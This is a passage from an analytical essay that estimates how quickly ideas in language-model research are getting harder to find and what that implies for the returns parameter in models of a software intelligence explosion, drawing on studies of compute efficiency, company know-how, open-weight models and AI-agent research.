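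A constant failure rate would not affect the trend. But if one idea in five survived testing in 2020 and one in twenty does now, each success takes four times as much effort, and the published papers could look the same. This would be a clear case of fishing-out, but nobody outside the laboratory could see it. It is plausible because a new idea now has to work in a much larger model, alongside many earlier improvements. In the Tencent experiments, HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion parameters but failed at 3 billion, which shows that an idea can stop working in a larger model even at modest sizes.

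Testing at scale is expensive as well. In a conversation about GPT-4.5 excerpted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's team mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs before the main one. The cost of a finished model does not include such experiments. Amodei makes this point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* about the $6 million DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost. The company reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei writes that companies use their extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model. If a laboratory doubles its research staff and its papers do not show it, the returns to research will also look better than they are.

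Outsiders also don't have a list of the data sources for current closed models, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is better because of its data or its design. This is difficult even for models with detailed documentation. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on the HellaSwag test with about a tenth of the compute, although Gopher used the inefficient Kaplan rule. The commenter found no technique in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Byrnes suggested that the training text might be the reason, since Gopher's collection contained about 20 times as much text from books as the collection used for the other two families. He added that better-tuned settings or undisclosed methods could also explain the gap.

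The GPT-4.5 team's account suggests that some of the unpublished work fits neither category. A team member says that compute was the main constraint up to GPT-4, and that research went into using it well. With GPT-4.5, data became a constraint for some purposes, and the team member expects a series of gains in data efficiency of "10% here, 20% there". Learning more from the same text may depend as much on new training methods as on better text.

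### Amodei's compute multipliers

The best-known insider estimate comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay, which describes frequent "compute multipliers". Amodei cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year for image recognition and guessed that the rate of improvement was now about 4× a year. Eight improvements of 1.2× each per year would produce that rate if they combined fully (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3).

Amodei's account of many small multipliers is consistent with the GPT-4.5 team's "10% here, 20% there". Neither account gives the number of people needed to find these improvements, so neither is direct evidence for or against fishing-out. Amodei's 4× is also a guess, made in an essay about export controls. He argues there that DeepSeek's low costs were merely on trend, and a faster trend makes that argument stronger. One of his supporting examples is a model that, 15 months after GPT-4, was better and sold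 for a tenth of the price, but that price difference also includes changes in hardware and profit margins.

Byrnes doubts the figure of 4× a year because it implies too much total progress. Over seven years it compounds to about 16,000×, and even on a cautious reading of the essay Byrnes gets at least 3,000×. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm account for perhaps 10× of that, and suspects that much of the rest is double-counting, with engineers' work to adapt training to larger clusters and newer chips counted as both better algorithms and more computing power. Amodei lists new generations of hardware among the things that "shift the curve", but does not make clear whether the 4× includes them.

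Commenters gave several answers, the simplest being that Amodei described the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018. If progress ran at 1.68× a year until 2020 and then sped up steadily to 4× a year by 2025, the total over seven years is about 330×, a tenth of what Byrnes took as the minimum.

Byrnes replied that a big acceleration would be surprising, because there was presumably more low-hanging fruit in 2020. Byrnes is assuming fishing-out here, so rejecting the estimate on this basis can't count as evidence of fishing-out. The reply also leaves out effort, since, as a commenter noted, many more people now work on language models.

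Another commenter collected figures for the share of their chips' peak capacity that large training runs achieved:

| Training run | Year | Share of peak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The highest share is less than twice the lowest, and the shares do not rise steadily, so better use of chips cannot explain much lasting progress. The figures fit Byrnes's view that engineers work hard just to maintain the same share as clusters grow, but they don't show whether Amodei counted that work.

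Amodei's figure of 4× a year may also exceed public measurements because it includes gains from better data, though Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests otherwise. Even with data included, public measurements fall short of 4×. Patel and Han found a joint gain of 15× from data and recipes between 2019 and 2025. Multiplying that by 3.6× for a sparse mixture-of-experts design gives 54×, or 1.9× a year. The missing factor of two a year could come from unpublished methods, hardware, or gains that grow with scale, or the 4× guess could be too high. Epoch AI's essay gives a higher guess of about 10× a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

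### Estimating company know-how from the outside

If a company has valuable secrets, its models should score better than their training compute predicts. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson looked for this pattern in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

logit(score) = b₀ + b·log₁₀C + period + company + remainder

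where the score is on the academic test MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures a lasting advantage of one developer. A term of size x is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(x/b), and b is 0.789.

Compute explains 32% of the differences in scores across all the models, and company effects explain about 14%. The largest part, 47%, is specific to each model. Among the main developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of this model-specific part uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company's know-how therefore does not raise the efficiency of every model it trains by the same factor.

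The company effects range from 2.3× for DeepSeek to about 61× for Nvidia and Microsoft, relative to small developers. The published coefficients give about 10× for OpenAI, 9× for Anthropic and 7× for Alibaba's Qwen. On these numbers, the most secretive companies have no clear lead over Alibaba, which releases Qwen's weights. But the method is least reliable for the companies whose unpublished research matters most. The estimate for OpenAI, for example, ranges from 1.4× to 79× within one standard error.

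Shared progress comes to 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. That figure depends heavily on which models the sample includes. The table gives the result for each sample, calculated from the paper's formula and coefficients.

| Sample | Gain by late 2023 to mid-2024 | Gain by mid-2024 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 7.8× | 7.5× |
| Major developers (122 models) | 1.5× | 2.2× |
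| Major developers, larger half | 40× | 51× |
| Major developers, smaller half | 0.6× | 1.7× |

In the full sample, all the shared progress came before mid-2024. This could be a sign of fishing-out, or of ideas no longer spreading between companies. It could as easily be noise, since many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models and the other samples show some later progress. The method's estimates for the same period range from 1.7× to 51×, so it cannot detect a moderate slowdown.

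Secrecy also affects Mertens and colleagues' finding that scale explains more than all of the improvement at the frontier. The best model in their data is GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed. They used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2. This is probably much too high, since it is eight times the largest pretraining run that Mohri and colleagues cite in 2026. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the coefficients stayed the same, scale would account for about 84% of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient for an OpenAI model. Scale remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute was estimated in this way. They also left out ten reasoning models. Including those somewhat reduces the share of frontier progress attributed to scale.

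Distillation weakens the conclusions about efficient small models. The study's example of a 50-fold saving in compute ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made this model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original, but the compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the original. Microsoft, the other developer with an effect of about 60×, is known for its Phi models, which Epoch AI gives as an example of training on synthetic data. The largest apparent secrets may therefore be partly due to compute used by other models that the study did not count.

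### Open weights and the gap to closed models

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which gave outsiders a rare look at its designs. The models are mixture-of-experts transformers with grouped-query attention, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU. Some of their attention layers cover only the latest 128 tokens. The larger model activates about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters, a share similar to DeepSeek's. Almost everything in the architecture was already public. This is some evidence against a large stock of secret designs, but not strong evidence, because OpenAI had good reason to keep its best ideas out of a model that rivals could copy. The weights also don't show which optimizer or training text OpenAI used, or which ideas failed.

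The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is better evidence about the rate of progress. Epoch AI's essay reports that it does much better than GPT-3 on the academic test MMLU, with about the same training compute. The essay infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year by comparing the model with the trend for OpenAI's earlier non-reasoning models. Over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, this compounds to between about 40× and 4,000×. Since the architecture is conventional, most of a gain near the top of that range would have to come from data and post-training, and part of it may also come from distillation.

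The gap between open and closed models gives another rough limit on how much secret methods are worth. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older. By December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the index Raschka reports. Suppose better methods and larger budgets each multiply the frontier's effective compute by 4 a year, or by 16 together. A 93-day lag is then about a 2× difference in effective compute, and some of that is due to the closed companies' larger budgets. If their secret methods were worth 100×, open developers could hardly stay so close without comparable secrets of their own.

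Developers of open models could get some of the benefit of better data and post-training by distilling closed models, without doing the research themselves. Their small lag behind closed models is therefore better evidence against a large hidden lead in architecture than against one in data. The comparison also covers only models that the public can use, and Amodei notes that companies sometimes train larger models that are not yet ready for release.

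### Publication records as a measure of difficulty

Economists who lack direct data on research effort sometimes study published papers instead. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, so they specialize, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison tested for this "burden of knowledge" in AI between 1983 and 2023. He used 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of co-authors and references rose in both groups, and faster among the preprints.

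These trends have other possible causes. A commenter suggested that graduate students now have to produce more papers and collaborate to do so, and that citation customs have changed. The commenter also thought that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas had become easier to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and said the result only slightly changed an already strong belief that the burden is rising. The journal sample is also an odd basis for conclusions about language models, because it includes a robotics journal but not NeurIPS, the conference where Google's researchers presented the transformer.

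The study ends in 2023, so the recent decline in disclosure cannot have affected it much. Extending it to 2026 would be harder. If companies withhold their most valuable results, a growing share of papers will come from universities and from companies that choose to publish. Team sizes in the published papers could then rise or fall because the mix of authors changed, and the papers would not show whether work at the leading laboratories had become harder or easier.

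## What the evidence implies for the returns parameter

The central parameter in models of AI takeoff, the returns parameter r, measures progress relative to research effort, so poor records of effort are a serious problem for these models. In the simplest model, a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips requires an r above 1. The measured gains in language models fit values of r from about 0.2 to 2, depending mostly on which gains are counted.

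### How to estimate r

The fuller version of the idea production equation is

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency A, E is research effort and θ is a constant. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of g_A = λ·g_E − β·g_A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The method therefore needs only two growth rates, not separate estimates of λ and β. Growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so tripling every year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

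The ratio equals r only if progress is steady. It understates r while progress is speeding up and overstates it while progress is slowing down. Ho and Whitfill, who applied this method to language models for Epoch AI in 2025, assumed a constant rate of progress but considered the evidence for it weak. They also thought reasoning models might have sped up progress.

### Published estimates

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each change improves its play. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted these improvements into equivalent increases in computing time, and measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. Epoch AI reports that they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1.1.

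For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The table shows the central estimates listed in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
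| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

None of the estimates differs significantly from 1. The computer vision estimate, for example, has a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The takeoff model is also about the cost of running AI researchers, whereas the vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Still, returns in software look high compared with those in the US economy as a whole, for which Epoch AI cites estimates of 0.25 and 0.32.

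Eth and Davidson started from these figures and adjusted them by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high if post-training and other improvements were counted in addition to training efficiency. They allowed for up to another doubling because new capabilities can be worth more than doing old tasks with less compute. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because growing amounts of hardware helped past progress, and a takeoff on fixed chips would not have that help. The upward adjustments may partly overlap, since estimates of training efficiency already express some new capabilities as reductions in compute.

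For language models, Forethought could cite only a preliminary remark from Epoch AI that r was at least as high as in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill later made two proper estimates. The first measured effort by counting papers on both natural language processing and deep learning, and its central value was above 1. But counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

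Their second estimate used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025:

- **Compute:** growth of 1.3, or about 3.7× a year.
- **Staff:** growth of 0.85, or about 2.3× a year.
- **Weight of compute in research effort:** 0.67.
- **Software efficiency:** growth of 1.1, or 3× a year.

The weight on compute comes from how OpenAI divided its spending. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting equity and only research staff raises the share to about 75%, and the weight used here, 0.67, is the average of the two. Effort therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, or 3.2× a year, and r is about 0.95. Using 59% or 75% as the weight instead changes r by only about 0.03.

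### Four measures of progress

This estimate uses the historical rate of software progress, 3× a year. The table keeps the growth of effort at 1.15 and changes only the rate of progress. The first two rates come from Patel and Han's experiments, the third from the 2024 study of historical models, and the last from Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

| Yearly gain | What it covers | Growth rate | r | Effort for the next doubling, relative to the last |
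|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Model recipes | 0.22 | 0.19 | 41× |
| 1.57× | Recipes and data | 0.45 | 0.39 | 5.9× |
| 3× | Pretraining in historical models | 1.10 | 0.95 | 2.1× |
| 10× | All training, including post-training (a guess) | 2.30 | 2.0 | 1.4× |

The highest value is about eleven times the lowest, even though every row uses the same effort data. A researcher who looks only at architecture and optimizers would find severe fishing-out, while one who accepts the 10× guess would conclude that research could easily speed itself up.

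The values are low partly because they divide the gain from recipes alone by all of OpenAI's effort, even though its staff and compute also produced better data and post-training. This understates the returns to research as a whole. The 10× figure matches the scope of the effort better, but it is a guess with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.4. The dates also don't match, since the 3× rate covers 2012 to 2023 and nobody knows whether effort grew as fast before 2022 as it did afterwards.

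A value of r below 1 would still allow rapid progress for a while. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the one before.

All these calculations also apply the equation far outside the conditions economists designed it for, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that with enough researchers the equation predicts unlimited progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. New models also take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training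 run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model.

### Ho's two corrections

Ho argues in an essay for Epoch AI that earlier estimates of r need two corrections in opposite directions. The first raises the rate of progress. Estimates based on 3× a year leave out most of post-training, and Ho now thinks the total is closer to 10×. With the same effort, this change only about doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Ho expects it to raise r several-fold.

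The increase could be smaller still if post-training also required more effort. The essay notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out these purchases. If this spending grew at the 3–4× a year that Millidge guessed, counting it would barely change the growth of effort, because the other inputs grew about as fast. Counting it would lower r only if it grew much faster than those inputs.

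The second correction is for scale-dependent gains, which grow with training budgets even without further research. Existing takeoff models attribute this growth to researchers, or to researchers and their experimental compute, so the models' values of r are too high if training budgets stop growing.

Forethought's doubling times, derived from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, suggest how large this effect could be. With the same growth in effort, the seven-month doubling time at actual budgets gives an r of about 1.0, and the 13-month doubling time at fixed compute gives 0.56. Even the lower figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for later improvements, 1.46× a year, gives an r of about 0.33.

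Applying both corrections at once is hard because nobody knows how much of the 10× came from larger budgets. If the share were the same as in the scaling experiments, r would fall from 2.0 to about 1.1, so the corrections would nearly cancel. The share may be smaller, since much of the 10× comes from data and post-training, which may depend less on scale. Ho considers the net effect unclear, but thinks a software intelligence explosion is now less likely than it seemed before these findings.

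### Staff, experiment compute or both

The choice of input alone can also move the estimate of r across the threshold. With progress at 3× a year, r is about 1.3 if one counts only OpenAI's staff and 0.85 if one counts only its compute.

Counting only staff makes sense if good ideas are scarce and cheap to test, as the two contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun found. Counting only compute makes sense if laboratories have more ideas than they can test, which is plausible when many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Most research probably needs both, and then the usual condition for a takeoff no longer applies. AI researchers add labour, but on a fixed stock of chips they don't add compute. Ho and Whitfill show that the condition becomes

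(1 − ε) · r > 1

where ε is the weight of compute. With ε = 0.67, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 26%. The relevant values are therefore a third of those in the table: 0.06, 0.13, 0.31 and 0.66. All are below 1, including the one based on the 10× guess. To reach the threshold, software efficiency would have had to grow about 33-fold a year. That is still within Ho's 80% interval.

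Forethought argues that compute may be less of a limit because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A laboratory that can train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop can test many more ideas. But better software had this effect in the past too, so an estimate that counts the savings as extra compute during a takeoff must also count them in the historical growth of effort. For progress at 3× a year, effort then grew by about 1.89 a year instead of 1.15, and r falls to 0.58. The ordinary threshold of 1 now applies, but efficiency would still have had to grow 33-fold a year for r to reach it. In this model, the savings therefore don't change the conclusion unless AI researchers reduce the compute per experiment, or make experiments more informative, at a faster rate than people did.

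Forethought suggests that AI researchers could get more from the same compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping unpromising runs early and learning more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. If small experiments are usually this informative, compute limits research less than its share of spending suggests.

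The limit could also be much tighter. The calculation with ε assumes that extra labour always helps by the same proportion, however little compute each researcher has. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula that economists use for inputs that are harder to substitute for each other. With equal weights for compute K and labour L, it is

F = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

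If ρ is −0.2 and K and L both start at 1, the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed, research effort can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32, times its starting level. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold. That would be a large acceleration, but it could not continue to build on itself.

The available data don't show how strongly a shortage of compute would limit the feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies divide their spending between compute and researchers. By Ho and Whitfill's summary of the results, compute and labour look like substitutes if experiments can be any size, but like very strong complements if researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. In the second case, a shortage of compute would stop the feedback loop at almost any plausible r.

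### A pool that empties

Estimates of r also depend on how researchers find improvements, as do predictions of what happens if compute stops growing. The simplest account, which underlies the idea production equation, is that researchers draw from a fixed pool of improvements and generally find the easier ones first. In this account, more chips let them run more experiments, but larger experiments don't reveal better ideas, and an improvement that saves a factor of 3 today will save the same factor in two years.

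If this is right, a freeze on compute would slow progress only by limiting the number of experiments. The past relation between effort and efficiency would otherwise continue, so historical estimates of r would be a reasonable guide to a takeoff. If the number of researchers were also fixed, progress would slow gradually. But this account is hard to reconcile with the scaling experiments, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

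### Pools that compute unlocks

In the August 2026 essay for Forethought, the researcher Tillman developed an alternative in which each range of compute has its own pool of improvements, and researchers gain access to new pools as budgets grow. An algorithm that saves a factor of 3 in today's models might save a factor of 100 in much larger ones. Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognize. At small scale, a poorly tuned baseline can hide a modest gain, but in 2026 even a badly implemented transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, a difference nobody could overlook.

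The case against an explosion is that growing budgets drove much of past progress, so research at constant compute would be slower than historical rates suggest. Forethought raised a similar possibility in 2025, that researchers may have been taking the easiest improvements at each new scale. Once hardware stops growing, they would have to keep drawing on the same pool of improvements, and returns would diminish faster than in any historical record.

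Tillman's account can also support the opposite conclusion. If each range of compute has its own pool of improvements, small gains at past scales are weak evidence about the gains available at future ones. If training budgets grow from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP before AI systems take over the research, those systems might find many improvements that were unavailable earlier, and r could be higher than any estimate from past data.

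On this account, a single value of r can't describe how a freeze on compute would affect progress, because the effect depends on when the freeze begins. Soon after a large increase in compute, researchers would still have a fresh pool of ideas and could make rapid progress for a while. If they had already worked at the same scale for years, progress would be slow from the start.

The account is hard to test because evidence from one pool may not apply to the next. It would help to test a series of new methods, each at several fixed compute budgets from the year it appeared. If later methods helped only above a certain scale, more compute probably made them possible. If they would have worked equally well in the small models of 2019, researchers took longer to find them.

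### Picking apples with better robots

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why AI agents can improve well-studied software but then quickly run out of ideas. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than humans but reaches only the lower branches, while humans can reach the whole tree.

Suppose agents can reach a share h of the possible improvements. Let H be human effort and G agent effort, each in units that leave 37% of the improvements within reach unfound. The share that nobody has found is then

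h·e^(−H−G) + (1 − h)·e^(−H)

With h = 0.4 and no human effort, three units of agent effort leave 62% of the improvements unfound. Three more units reduce this only to 60%. One unit of human effort at that point would reduce it to 22%, because humans can also reach the upper branches.

Cunningham and Shetty connect this to the idea production equation by making efficiency depend on the logarithm of the unfound share. With human effort alone, r is then constant. In the example, agents can never add more than 0.51 units of human effort (−ln 0.6), however much a laboratory spends on them, so r falls toward zero for any one generation of agents. The next generation can reach higher branches, so it brings another jump followed by diminishing returns.

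In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-optimized program. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. It found about 20 that worked, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training roughly 11% faster. Claude Fable 5 later did far better than GPT-5.5 on the speedrun's optimizer track, which is also consistent with large jumps between generations.

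In this model, progress at constant compute comes in bursts as long as each generation of agents can help build a better one. The process continues only if enough undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach and finding them extends that reach far enough. Cunningham and Shetty expect relatively few easy improvements for agents in pretraining, because experiments there are slow and expensive. They expect more in areas such as prompting, where an agent can test changes cheaply.

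The model describes a period in which agents cannot yet do everything human researchers can. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post about the model, concludes that experiments with agents will show diminishing returns as long as the agents can't automate all of AI research, even if a later system that could do so would start an explosion. Current agents' diminishing returns are therefore weak evidence about r after full automation.

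### How the AI Futures model handles diminishing returns

The forecasting group AI Futures Project uses β in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) to set how much extra research effort each further improvement takes. The model also includes AI systems' "research taste", meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. If research taste improves fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, research in the model speeds up even without more compute or better coding.

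The forecasters call their estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find "fairly aggressive", meaning that it favours a fast takeoff. Even so, the median result is slightly below the threshold of r = 1. If only research taste improves, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations (r above 1), and in 17% each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last (r of about 2 or more). These percentages mostly reflect the forecasters' judgement, because only some of the model's parameters are based on data.

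An error in the group's earlier timelines model shows how much β can matter. The model implicitly set β to zero, so AI that doubled research output would have permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency. The group corrected this and also lowered its estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research. Together, the two changes made the median forecast for superhuman coding about two years later. The speedrun also gives a β near zero after record 19, but that period covers only about one doubling of speed, too little to justify using zero in a forecast.

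### Findings that would change r

The table shows how several possible findings would change an estimate of r, if everything else stayed the same.

| Finding | Effect on r | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training gains are larger than current estimates | Up | More progress for the same effort |
| Academic research contributed much of the progress | Up | Effort outside the large companies probably grew more slowly |
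| Published gains overlap or apply only to benchmarks | Down | Real progress was slower |
| Each published success now follows more failed attempts | Down, if papers measure effort | Effort grew faster than the number of papers |
| Larger training budgets produced part of the gain | Down at constant compute | Researchers get less of the credit |
| Laboratories publish fewer new architectures | None | The number of designs measures neither total progress nor effort |
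| Staff moved from architecture to data | None | Total effort stayed the same |

Better evidence on how far compute limits research could matter more than any of these, because giving compute a weight of 0.67 cuts r to a third of its full value. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, the takeoff model could use an r close to the full value. But the experiment would mainly measure how well people cope with little compute, and researchers with small budgets couldn't test whether their improvements still work in the largest models.

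The last row of the table is relevant to the history of language models because developers seem to have shifted effort toward data and post-training after 2020. If total progress and total effort stayed the same, so did r, even though new architectures became rarer. Comparing gains in architecture with a laboratory's total staff could therefore be misleading, but the error is small when effort is growing this fast. If the share of effort going to model recipes had fallen from 80% to 20% between 2019 and 2025, effort on recipes would still have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and r for recipes would be 0.23 instead of 0.19.

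Moving to a new area can also hide fishing-out for a while. If researchers leave architecture because good ideas there now take more effort to find, and they find easier gains in data, the overall r may stay constant even as each area becomes harder. The overall r would then fall once the easy gains in data ran out too, unless researchers found another new area.
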